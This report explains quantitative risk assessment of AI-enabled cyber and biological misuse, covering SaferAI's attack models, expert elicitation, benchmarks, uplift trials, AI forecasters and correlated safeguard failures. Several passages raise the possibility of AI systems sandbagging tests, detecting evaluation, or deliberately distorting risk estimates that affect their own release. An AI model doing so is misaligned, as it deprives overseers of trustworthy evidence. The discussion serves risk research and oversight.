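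mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the curve for the number of groups peaks at 30 but runs from 15 to 75, with a mean of 35. If attempts per group peak at 8 and run from 4 to 24, their mean is 10. If damage peaks at $3 million and runs from $1 million to $11 million, its mean is $4 million. With an average success probability of 0.045 and independent factors, the expected damage is 35 × 10 × 0.045 × $4 million = $63 million. That is almost double the earlier $32.4 million, although the best guesses are the same. The average is higher because each of these three quantities could exceed its best guess by more than it could fall short.

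This calculation gives an average but no range. To get a range, the analyst uses Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value from every curve, multiplies the values, records the result and starts again. Three draws for the manufacturers might look like this:

| Groups | Attempts per group | Probability of success | Damage per success | Annual damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 6 | 0.03 | $2 million | $7.9 million |
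| 35 | 11 | 0.05 | $4 million | $77 million |
| 60 | 18 | 0.07 | $8 million | $605 million |

After thousands of draws, the analyst sorts the results and reads off the median and other percentiles, such as the 5th and 95th. In Murray and colleagues' version, each draw takes all its values from one expert, so a pessimistic expert's estimates are used together.

The resulting range covers only epistemic uncertainty, here about the average annual damage. Actual damage would vary from year to year even if every input were known exactly. With an average of 10.8 independent successful attacks a year, about nine years in ten would have between 6 and 16. The simulation's 95th percentile is therefore a level that the average has a 5% chance of exceeding, not the damage that would be exceeded in one year out of 20. To compare the result with a risk limit, a regulator would need a second layer of simulation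 for the year-to-year variation. Murray and colleagues list such a layer as a possible extension but left it out for simplicity. They also expect their method to underestimate total risk when rare, enormous losses make up much of it, and they recommend modelling those losses separately.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

In a companion paper, also from December 2025, SaferAI's researchers applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They split each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under 14 objectives. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, the researchers used estimates from a language model simulating several experts.

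The researchers estimated the baseline from crime statistics and case histories, mostly from before attackers widely used AI. For ransomware against small companies, they assumed 10 criminal groups, each making 200 attempts a year. With a 6.4 percent chance of success per attempt and a cost of about $0.8 million per victim, the expected damage is about $102 million a year. The data behind these inputs are poor. For example, the researchers assumed that 30 percent of victims pay a ransom, but industry estimates range from about 30 to 56 percent, partly because the surveys cover different kinds of incident.

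An outside expert reviewed every baseline. To test this kind of review, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved a single expert and shows only that a specialist notices figures that are clearly wrong.

The researchers then compared the baseline with the best AI available in late 2025 and with a hypothetical "saturated" level, at which AI could solve the hardest tasks they used from two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. They assumed that attackers had full use of the AI, with no working safeguards, and that defenders did not improve their defences in response.

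| Attacker | Attack | Expected damage with late-2025 AI | Chance of success with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Email fraud against smaller organisations | Higher, with the largest ratio of the nine | Higher |
| Individual or tiny group | Data theft and extortion | Higher | No improvement |
| Individual or tiny group | Stealing and selling access to company networks | Higher | Higher |
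| Crime syndicate | Flooding online services with traffic | Higher | Higher |
| Crime syndicate | Ransomware against small companies | Higher | Higher |
| Crime syndicate | Ransomware against large companies | Lower | Higher |
| Leading state-level group | Sabotage of a regional power company | Higher | Higher |
| Leading state-level group | Sabotage of a major power company | Higher | Higher |
| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage against a weapons maker | Lower | No improvement |

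Expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two. The simulated experts argued that it fell because the AI of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But some of the decrease came from how they expressed uncertainty. The baseline ranges often had a long tail on one side, while the simulated experts tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges. In the manufacturers example, narrowing the range for damage from $1–11 million to $2–4 million would cut the mean damage from $4 million to $3 million, even with the same best guess. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI hindered attackers, and the narrower, more symmetrical ranges may also have made some of the increases look too small.

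Risk rose further at the saturated level. For sabotage of a major power company, the simulated experts thought that late-2025 AI could not yet help much with the most sophisticated parts of the attack but that AI at the saturated level probably could.

The largest contributor to the increases varied across the nine models. In some scenarios it was the number of attackers, and in others it was the chance of success or the damage. It was never the number of attempts per attacker, because the simulated experts expected more frequent attacks to run into practical limits and attract police attention. The researchers found no clear sign that AI would let ransomware attackers move on to larger, better-defended victims, and their results for attacks on power companies were mixed.

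The model's results are very uncertain. For ransomware against small companies, using the simulated experts' inputs, 90 percent of the results for late-2025 AI lie between about $9 million and $1.7 billion a year, a nearly 200-fold range. At the saturated level, 90 percent of the results lie between $30 million and $2.9 billion. A regulator who had set a limit of $500 million for this scenario could not have told from the model whether late-2025 AI met it.

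A standard would also have to specify which statistic the regulator should use, and use the same one for the baseline and the AI estimate. When the researchers compared the means of both simulations, the risk was higher with late-2025 AI. The most likely result for late-2025 AI is $103 million, almost the same as the $102 million baseline, but this doesn't show that AI made no difference, because the $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution and the $102 million is a product of best guesses.

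The researchers present the results as illustrations of what such models can provide, and warn against basing decisions on the exact numbers without further validation. They consider the models more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defences to strengthen first. For example, the human experts' estimates for ransomware against small companies suggest that attackers without AI fail more often at gaining administrator rights than at spreading through the network, while attackers with late-2025 AI fail more often at spreading. A defender could use this comparison without trusting the dollar figures, but would still be relying on a small panel's judgement.

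### How quickly the results age

The "state of the art" AI in these results is more than a year old. The researchers collected the benchmark scores in October 2025, when the best agents solved 55 percent of Cybench's tasks and 12.5 percent of BountyBench's. Public models now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The saturated level, hypothetical then, probably describes today's AI better than the "state of the art" level does.

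Jackson and colleagues' September 2026 review of the field still described the December 2025 models, and no newer estimates appear to be public. Updating the estimates should take little work, since the experts have already translated several levels of benchmark score into values for each factor. But once AI models solve nearly every benchmark task, the translation can't capture further improvement, and somebody has to choose harder tasks and question the experts again. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that risk modelling and AI evaluation both have too few resources to keep up.

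The baseline is also getting harder to measure. As attackers come to use AI routinely, fewer incidents show what they could do without it. Jackson and colleagues think that experiments comparing people working with and without AI may eventually be the only way to measure uplift.

The equation also leaves out how attackers and defenders react to each other. In the manufacturers example, AI more than doubles an attempt's chance of success. That would make crime more profitable, which might attract more than the 30 groups assumed, but manufacturers would also have more reason to spend money on security. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers.

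*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes representing the wider system with a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable's probability depends on the variables pointing to it. SaferAI also uses such networks, but mainly to combine the steps of a single attack. According to Jackson and colleagues, the broader version can include defensive measures as variables, which helps show the balance between attack and defence. But a standard Bayesian network can't contain loops, so it doesn't easily represent attackers and defenders responding to each other over time.

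### Asking experts for the total

Instead of estimating each factor, an analyst could ask experts how much damage they expect overall. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* did this for worms, which are programs that spread by themselves from one computer to another. The experts' median estimate of total annual damage was two to five times higher, in the tens of billions of dollars, if AI that could enable worm attacks were widely available. They also judged that wide availability of this AI would make a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 about three times as likely. This second result is closer to what a risk limit requires, because it is a probability of a stated amount of harm. The sample was small, and the estimates were very uncertain.

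Direct estimates of the total also let experts allow for factors the analyst didn't think to include, such as governments stepping in or companies repairing their software faster. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together or what the steps leave out. A step-by-step model can hide this disagreement because the analyst chooses how to combine the steps and what to include.

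On the other hand, experts who give only a total may be imagining quite different attacks. SaferAI's experts found narrower questions easier to answer, and a total on its own doesn't show which safeguard would reduce it most. It would make sense to collect both kinds of estimate. A large gap between them would suggest that the model omits something important or that the experts have misjudged how the steps combine. SaferAI hopes to collect both but hasn't yet had the time or money.

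### Where the equation fits

The equation works best when attacks are frequent, each has an identifiable attacker and a clear sequence of steps, and the harm can be counted. Many cyberattacks meet these conditions. Even for cyberattacks, the nine models cover only part of the danger. Jackson and colleagues say that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk, which can help set priorities but are poorly suited to showing that a system is safe.

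Biological misuse has a similar structure, with people who make attempts, steps they must complete, and deaths that can be counted. SaferAI has begun to apply the method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years at least sets an upper bound on the baseline. But there are too few cases to calculate success rates for individual steps, as an analyst might for ransomware, and most of the expected harm could come from a single very unlikely event. Biological misuse also lacks a shared catalogue of steps like the one for cyberattacks, so two teams might divide the same scenario differently and have trouble comparing their results.

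Murray and colleagues believe the method could extend to harmful manipulation and to loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes and people can't stop them. Loss of control is harder to model because the risk doesn't exist without AI, so there is no baseline for expressing the uplift as a ratio. An analyst could count AI systems in use instead of attackers, and opportunities to escape control instead of attempts, but nobody has a record from which to estimate how often a system would try to escape. A system that deliberately did badly on tests would also make every factor inferred from its scores too low. SaferAI is taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control.

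Murray and colleagues do not claim that the method works for harms such as bias or disruption of the labour market. If millions of employers gradually hire fewer junior staff because of AI, no single event starts the scenario and there are no attempts that succeed or fail. Each employer's decision also changes the conditions for the others. Multiplying actors, attempts and success rates would not give the total effect, though an economist might estimate it with a model of the labour market.

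## Estimating the inputs from experts, benchmarks and language models

SaferAI's nine cyber models need thousands of estimates, and crime records supply only some of the baseline figures. The rest come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from experts and combining them. Two equally good panels can produce very different numbers if their analysts word the questions or average the answers differently. A standard can specify the wording and the averaging method, although it can't make the experts better informed.

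### Delphi rounds and the IDEA protocol

In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer the same questions anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity reduces the influence of famous or forceful members.

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a three-round Delphi study of AI risks conducted in late 2025. The panel of 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years on current trends, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. *New paper prioritizing risks from AI* defines a catastrophic outcome as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. This in effect equates one death with $100,000, while PRA for AI's lower severity levels equate it with $10 million. The result shows that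 experts worry about many kinds of risk, but a regulator couldn't compare the 10 percent with a limit on deaths, because financial losses alone can count as catastrophic.

The IDEA protocol is a variant of Delphi named after its four stages: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts study the evidence, make individual estimates, and then discuss their differences with a facilitator. The facilitator uses the discussion to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and doesn't push the group to agree. The experts then estimate again, and the analyst combines this second set of estimates mathematically.

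SaferAI lets experts state their own confidence in a range, a practice that comes from this protocol. It reduces overconfidence, because people asked for a 90 percent range usually make it too narrow. The analyst then has to make the ranges comparable. Suppose an expert's best guess is 0.15, with a range of 0.10 to 0.25 and 60 percent confidence. A common way to convert this to 90 percent is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, which gives a range of 0.075 to 0.30. SaferAI instead fits a curve to each expert's answers. The two methods can give different tails, so a standard would have to choose one.

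### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at TU Delft, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The analyst knows the answers to these questions but the experts don't. For each one, an expert gives a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true answers if the expert is well calibrated. The analyst measures the departure from this pattern with

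2 × N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in interval i, and pᵢ is the share that should have. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For three invented experts and 20 questions, the scores would be:

| Expert | True answers in the four intervals | Departure | Calibration score |
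|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 1.8 | 0.62 |
| C | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.4 | 0.0001 |

The analyst multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that experts gain little by giving ranges so wide that they are almost certain to contain the truth. An expert whose calibration is below a chosen cut-off gets no weight. Expert C, whose 90 percent ranges contained the truth only half the time, would have almost no influence even without the cut-off.

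Cooke's method weights experts by measured performance rather than reputation, but it needs test questions that resemble the real ones. For AI risk, these might be about the result of an unpublished trial or a police force's latest count of ransomware cases. Someone who answers them well may still have no special insight into what a much more capable AI system would change. With a panel of nine, the weighting could also let one or two people determine the result. SaferAI gave its experts equal weight.

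### Why the pooling rule has to be fixed

Suppose three experts put the annual probability of a disaster at 0.1, 1 and 10 percent. The table shows the results of combining their estimates in four ways, and what each result would be if the most optimistic expert had said one in a billion instead.

| Rule | Result | Result with the lower estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Geometric mean | 1% | 0.01% |
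| Median | 1% | 1% |
| Highest estimate | 10% | 10% |

With a risk limit of 2 percent, the system would fail under the arithmetic mean and pass under the geometric mean, even though both are calculated from the same expert estimates.

Each mean can be reasonably defended. If one of the experts is right and nobody knows which, the probability of the disaster is the arithmetic mean. If all three are estimating the same quantity imperfectly, and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean is the more natural estimate. The arithmetic mean is the safer choice for a limit on catastrophes because one dismissive expert can't pull it down very far. But it gives alarmed experts a lot of influence, and in the example one person accounts for 90 percent of the result.

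The result also depends on whether the experts' estimates are averaged before or after they are multiplied. Suppose an attack has two steps, and one expert gives each a probability of 0.1 while another gives each 0.5. Averaging the estimates at each step and then multiplying gives 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Multiplying each expert's own estimates first gives 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. SaferAI's simulation takes the second approach. Studies of AI risk have used means, medians and, in PRA for AI, the highest well-argued estimate, so their results aren't directly comparable. A standard would need to specify the rule for combining estimates before anyone saw them, and require assessors to publish the individual estimates.

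### From hacking tasks to a probability

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried the IDEA protocol on one step of a cyberattack, in which criminals who have tricked their way into a large company's systems must create and install working malware. Professional forecasters in another study had estimated a 25 percent chance of success without AI.

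The researchers chose five tasks from the hacking benchmark Cybench. The fastest human teams had needed between 7 minutes and five and a half hours to solve them. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that task were the hardest their AI could reliably solve. The experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes per task, including five for discussion.

Nine experts attended the two-hour workshop. Two left halfway through and the researchers excluded two others who had misunderstood the question, so only five people's estimates remained for the harder tasks. The experts thought that the AI models available at the time would raise the chance of success to between 30 and 35 percent. AI that could solve the hardest tasks would raise it to between 40 and 65 percent. These are the average final estimates for the first four tasks, worked out from the individual answers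 that the researchers published:

| Fastest human solution | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours | 58% | 33% |

The groups' estimates were almost the same at first and then diverged. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so AI that could solve such tasks would help them a great deal. Group B thought the tasks were well-defined, isolated puzzles, while real malware has to handle many connected problems at once.

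Discussion probably increased the gap between the groups. On the four-hour task, one member of Group A began at 40 percent, heard from colleagues at 55 and 60, and moved to 55. On the easiest task, a member of Group B went from 75 percent to 30. The second change may have corrected a misunderstanding, but both experts ended up close to the estimates of others in their group. With only one group, the results would have looked more certain than they were. A standard could require at least two groups that don't communicate until all have finished.

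The experts also asked how good the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the task every time or only once. Different answers would justify different probabilities. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one of SaferAI's modellers similarly noted that experts often interpret even very narrow questions differently. SaferAI later fixed one ambiguity by defining "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times in ten. Some participants also felt pressure to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Assigning different tasks to different experts would avoid this but require a larger panel.

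### The nine-expert panel

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer study by SaferAI, on ransomware attacks against small companies. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability, giving a range and a written reason for each of the 50 estimates. The experts worked in their own time, met online to discuss disagreements, and then gave a second set of estimates. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, led the discussion.

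The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI became more capable. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while a number of attackers has no upper limit. But in a model that multiplies its factors, a threefold disagreement about the number of attackers matters as much as a threefold disagreement about the chance of success. Hacking tasks also provide little evidence about how many people will turn to crime, so better crime statistics might improve the model more than another hacking benchmark.

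The researchers checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group average, as they might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This shows that one expert's range may not mean the same as another's, which is the problem that Cooke's test questions address. It doesn't show who was right, because the whole group could be wrong.

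Two experts' answers looked like mistakes or inattention. One gave a value with AI that was a third of the baseline, and the other gave the same value for all five levels of ability. Software could flag such answers and prompt the expert to confirm them. A standard could require this check, which would take little effort.

### Why benchmark scores map poorly to probabilities

Murray and colleagues use the term "inference gap" for the distance between a test result and its real-world consequences. Experts have to use judgement to get from one to the other, and Groups A and B reached different conclusions from the same test results. More hacking puzzles would not have settled their disagreement.

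Some of the gap comes from the purpose of benchmarks. Jackson and colleagues point out that evaluators design them to be repeatable and to compare AI models under controlled conditions. Risk modellers need to estimate what happens when a person with imperfect skills uses the AI against a defender who reacts. Participants in their workshop also worried that developers might tune AI models to do well on a test, or that the models might detect that they were being tested.

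The choice of benchmarks is narrow as well. Murray and colleagues considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and used two. Many of the others consisted of multiple-choice questions, which don't resemble an attack, or relied on another AI model for scoring. Neither benchmark they used measures the ability to deceive people, so the simulated experts in the email fraud scenario had to estimate how much AI would help fraudsters based on the hacking tasks it could solve.

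Even ranking the tasks by difficulty takes judgement. Cybench ranks them by how long the fastest human team took, but a task can take a long time because it is tedious rather than difficult. BountyBench had no reliable measure of difficulty, so the researchers had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, combined the rankings, and asked a cybersecurity expert to check part of the result. A standard could avoid some of these problems by requiring benchmarks designed for particular steps of a scenario. Jackson and colleagues see progress in more realistic tests, such as the simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses.

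### Forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies forecasting, asked experts for the probability of the final harm instead of the probability of each step. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the 2025 study, in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters took part. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then estimated it again under various assumptions about AI and safeguards. These are the experts' median answers:

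| Assumption | Annual probability |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

This baseline is a forecast for the world as the experts expected it to be, so unlike SaferAI's baselines, it may already include some risk from AI. The safeguards were closed models with protection against jailbreaks, and a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. According to these medians, the safeguards would remove about 90 percent of the increase.

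The experts gave the harm a probability a quarter of a percentage point higher if AI did well on a written test than if it enabled half of all non-experts to make a live virus. The second condition is much closer to the harm, so the answers may be too rough for such a small difference to mean much. The fivefold increase over the baseline is more informative. The generalist forecasters' results were similar.

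Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. This doesn't establish that the experts' real estimate should have been 1.5 percent, because a conditional forecast doesn't isolate the effect of its condition. Alexander (2026) illustrates this with an election in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. A party may win because the economy is already bad, so a forecast of a bad economy if that party wins doesn't show that its policies would cause one. Similarly, experts told to assume an early success on the virology test might infer that AI was progressing quickly in general, and raise their estimate for that reason too. A question for a PRA should therefore state what else to hold fixed.

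### What randomised trials add

An uplift study directly measures how much AI helps people do a task, which experts otherwise have to infer from a benchmark. Researchers randomly assign people to attempt the task with or without AI and compare how often each group succeeds. Randomisation makes it unlikely that the people with AI were more skilled to begin with.

The research group Active Site ran such a trial in mid-2025 with 153 novices, who attempted laboratory tasks similar to the steps needed to produce a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers' best estimate for a typical task was a 1.4-fold increase in success, but the uncertainty ranged from a decrease of about a quarter to a 2.6-fold increase. So few people finished that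 the trial could easily have missed a doubling in the completion rate.

This illustrates the inference gap well. When the trial took place, AI could already match expert virologists on the written test about laboratory work, but that evidently didn't mean it could turn novices into competent laboratory workers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* compares earlier forecasts with the trial's results, which superforecasters had predicted more accurately than experts in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028. They also thought that the probability of an outbreak would be about twice as high if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. The risk would double in this way if roughly a quarter of it rose in proportion to novices'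 laboratory skills and the rest didn't change (0.25 × 5 + 0.75 = 2). A PRA that multiplied the whole risk by five would produce an estimate 2.5 times as high as the forecasters'.

Trials also have limits: the volunteers aren't criminals, the tasks are safe substitutes, and the results apply to the AI models of the time. Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks for their method largely because trials are expensive and go out of date quickly. A sensible compromise would be to run an occasional trial on a critical step and use the result to correct how experts interpret benchmark scores. If a model scored well but the trial showed little uplift, the experts would have a reason to lower their estimates for similar steps.

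### Who should be on the panel

Jackson and colleagues report that people who understand both AI and the field in question are rare. Generalist forecasters are easier to find and often do as well as specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions settled by mid-2025.

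Forecasts of AI progress are an exception. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of events and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. A standard could keep this weakness out of a PRA by asking for probabilities that assume a stated level of AI ability, as SaferAI does, and measuring the actual level later. Superforecasters would then apply their skills without having to predict when AI would reach that level.

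### Language models as estimators

A human panel may need up to a month of part-time work to complete one of SaferAI's nine risk models, so the researchers used simulated experts for eight of them. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts with different cybersecurity backgrounds. In each role, Claude analysed a benchmark task, considered what an AI able to solve it could do in a real attack, made an estimate, checked it for over- or underconfidence, and gave a final estimate. A human expert reviewed the results for implausible values.

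Murray and colleagues could compare the simulated panel with the nine human experts on ransomware against small companies. They found that the panel's probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 percent away. Its quantity estimates were often lower, by as much as 70 percent. Errors like this compound when the risk model multiplies its factors.

The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did. That isn't much evidence of accuracy, because five identities given to one model share its training and probably its mistakes. For some factors, the simulated experts gave a lower estimate for AI that could solve a harder task, although the instructions said this AI could also solve all the easier ones. Human experts rarely did this, but they had seen all the tasks together, which may have encouraged them to raise their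 estimates with task difficulty.

A separate SaferAI report by Quarks and colleagues, published in December 2025, tested whether such estimates make sense. The simulated experts could partly predict how hard Cybench tasks were from their descriptions. They expected more harm from more capable AI, and their answers changed sensibly when the attackers became more skilled or the defences stronger. The simulated experts agreed closely with one of two human groups. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the estimates are coherent and change in plausible directions, but that nobody has shown their absolute values to be accurate.

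In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) have the simulated experts share their reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. They argue that such panels would be cheap enough to use widely. SaferAI had tried a second round and found it made little difference. Some of these studies report a high correlation between simulated and human estimates, but correlation is a weak test for a PRA. If estimates were always ten times too low, they would correlate perfectly with the true values, yet every unsafe system could still pass the assessment.

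### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a public dashboard, which the institute launched in September 2026, on which AI models estimate the probability of catastrophes. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources, and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The dashboard reports the median forecast of four models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

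The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the first forecasts alongside the answers human experts gave to a similar question a few months earlier. A catastrophe here means an event caused by AI that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population.

| Period | AI models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
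| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The AI models gave higher estimates than the human experts, while SaferAI's simulated panel had given lower ones. The studies used different models and very different questions, but together their results suggest that no single correction factor would bring AI estimates into line with human ones. The models' estimates for 2050 also varied, from 1.5 percent to 7.5 percent. All four models come from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, so their estimates may be less independent than those of four human experts.

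AIRO also covers smaller harms, such as incidents that cause 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. That equates a death with $2.2 million. The Delphi study and PRA for AI each use a different value.

The reason to take these forecasts seriously is the models' record on other questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on a benchmark of ordinary forecasting questions. The forecasting company Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts date from 2024. Even so, Alexander wrote in November that AI now equals or beats the best human forecasters on such questions.

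PRA mostly needs answers to conditional questions. The probability of each step in a scenario depends on the previous steps having succeeded, and estimates of uplift depend on an assumed level of AI ability. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, FRI had found AI models significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. FRI is working on a new test. Until its results are available, success on ordinary questions is only indirect evidence that AI can supply a PRA's inputs.

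### AI systems estimating the risk of AI systems

One objection to simulated experts is that AI systems would be estimating the danger of systems like themselves, which Jackson and colleagues call "epistemic circularity". The term covers two problems that need different remedies.

One problem with AI estimators is that they may share the same errors. If the text that AI models learn from underrates what AI can do, estimators trained on similar text may all underrate it too. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. AI solved one in September. This example supports testing both human and AI estimators on questions with known answers, and basing estimates on trials and incident data wherever possible. It doesn't support using only humans, because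 human experts made the same mistake.

The other problem is that a capable model might deliberately distort its estimate if it recognises that the answer will affect whether developers may release it or a related system. Test questions offer little protection, because the model could answer them honestly and distort only the estimates that matter. Assessors could hide which system they are evaluating, or use models from several developers. An older and less capable model might be less likely to scheme, but it might also be worse at predicting what a newer one could do.

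Jackson and colleagues don't think these problems justify excluding AI estimates altogether, since there are too few human experts to do the work. They call for more validation, a mix of methods, and human oversight. They add that policymakers may trust a human panel more even when AI is just as accurate. Human experts can also have conflicts of interest, especially if they work for the company whose system is under review.

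The objection matters more for some questions than for others. An AI model has little obvious reason to distort an estimate of how often office workers open forged attachments, and a company can check the estimate against its own records. But the model could have a strong reason to distort an estimate of how likely a model of the same kind is to try to evade its developers' control, and there are hardly any records to check that estimate against. A standard could accept simulated experts for the first kind of input and require an independent human panel for the second.

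## Combining probabilities when events are not independent

Multiplying probabilities gives the chance that several events all happen only if each probability allows for the earlier events having happened. An analyst who ignores this can get the total wrong by a factor of a thousand, even with good estimates for every step. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependence between events, and Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume independence.

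### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose a developer has three safeguards against dangerous requests. The model is trained to refuse them, one filter screens what users type, and another screens the answers. Each safeguard fails with probability 0.01. If the failures are independent, all three fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

But the developer may have trained all three on the same examples, so that a request in a rare language gets past every one of them. This would be a common-cause failure. Engineers often estimate its probability with the beta-factor model, which the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming proposed in the 1970s. The analyst assumes that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that disables all the safeguards at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. For *n* safeguards that each fail with probability *p*:

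P(all fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

If three safeguards each fail with probability 0.01, and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause (β = 0.1), the probability that all three fail is 0.001 + 0.009³, or about one in a thousand. Nearly all of this risk comes from the shared cause. A fourth safeguard of the same kind would therefore hardly reduce it, though an analyst who assumed independence would expect a hundredfold reduction. Halving β would cut the risk by about half.

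| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that all three safeguards fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million |
| 0.01% | 2 in a million |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| All | 1 in 100 |

IEC 61508 includes a checklist for choosing β, with questions such as whether the safeguards use different technology and whether different people maintain them. The resulting values range from 0.5 to 10 percent. AI developers have no such checklist, but they can test for shared failures by sending the same 10,000 attacks to each of the three safeguards. Each should miss about 100. The expected number of attacks that all three miss is 0.01 if the safeguards fail independently and about 10 if β is 10 percent.

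Showing that safeguards are independent is much harder. If no attack in the test got past all three, the developer could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the joint failure rate was below about 1 in 3,300, and only for attacks like those tested. Real attackers look for requests that defeat every safeguard and reuse the ones they find.

The beta-factor model is also crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables every safeguard, while some shared causes disable only two out of three. More detailed versions use separate fractions for failures of pairs and larger groups, but they need more data.

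### One ability behind several steps

Attackers' successes can be linked too. Suppose an attack has three steps, and the AI system carrying it out is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong system completes each step with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.1. The average for each step is 0.5, and multiplying three of these gives 0.125. But a system that is strong at one step is strong at all of them, so the correct calculation is:

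0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 0.365

Multiplying step by step gives the same answer if the analyst updates the probabilities after each success. The first step succeeds with probability 0.5. That success raises the chance that the system is strong from 0.5 to 0.9, so the second step succeeds with probability 0.82. After two successes the system is almost certainly strong, and the third step succeeds with probability 0.89. The product, 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, is again 0.365.

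Jackson and colleagues expect AI capabilities to be highly correlated in this way. For example, a model that is useful for writing malware is probably also useful for evading detection. SaferAI's scenario method avoids part of the problem because its experts estimate every step for the same stated level of AI ability. An analyst who is unsure of the level should multiply the steps' probabilities within each level before averaging across levels.

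Assuming independence can also make the risk look too large. If the three steps were alternative ways into a network, and any one were enough, assuming independence would give a 0.875 chance of getting in. The correct figure would be 0.635, because a weak system would probably fail at all three. Many risk models contain both required steps and alternative routes, so no single safety margin would correct for ignoring the dependence between events.

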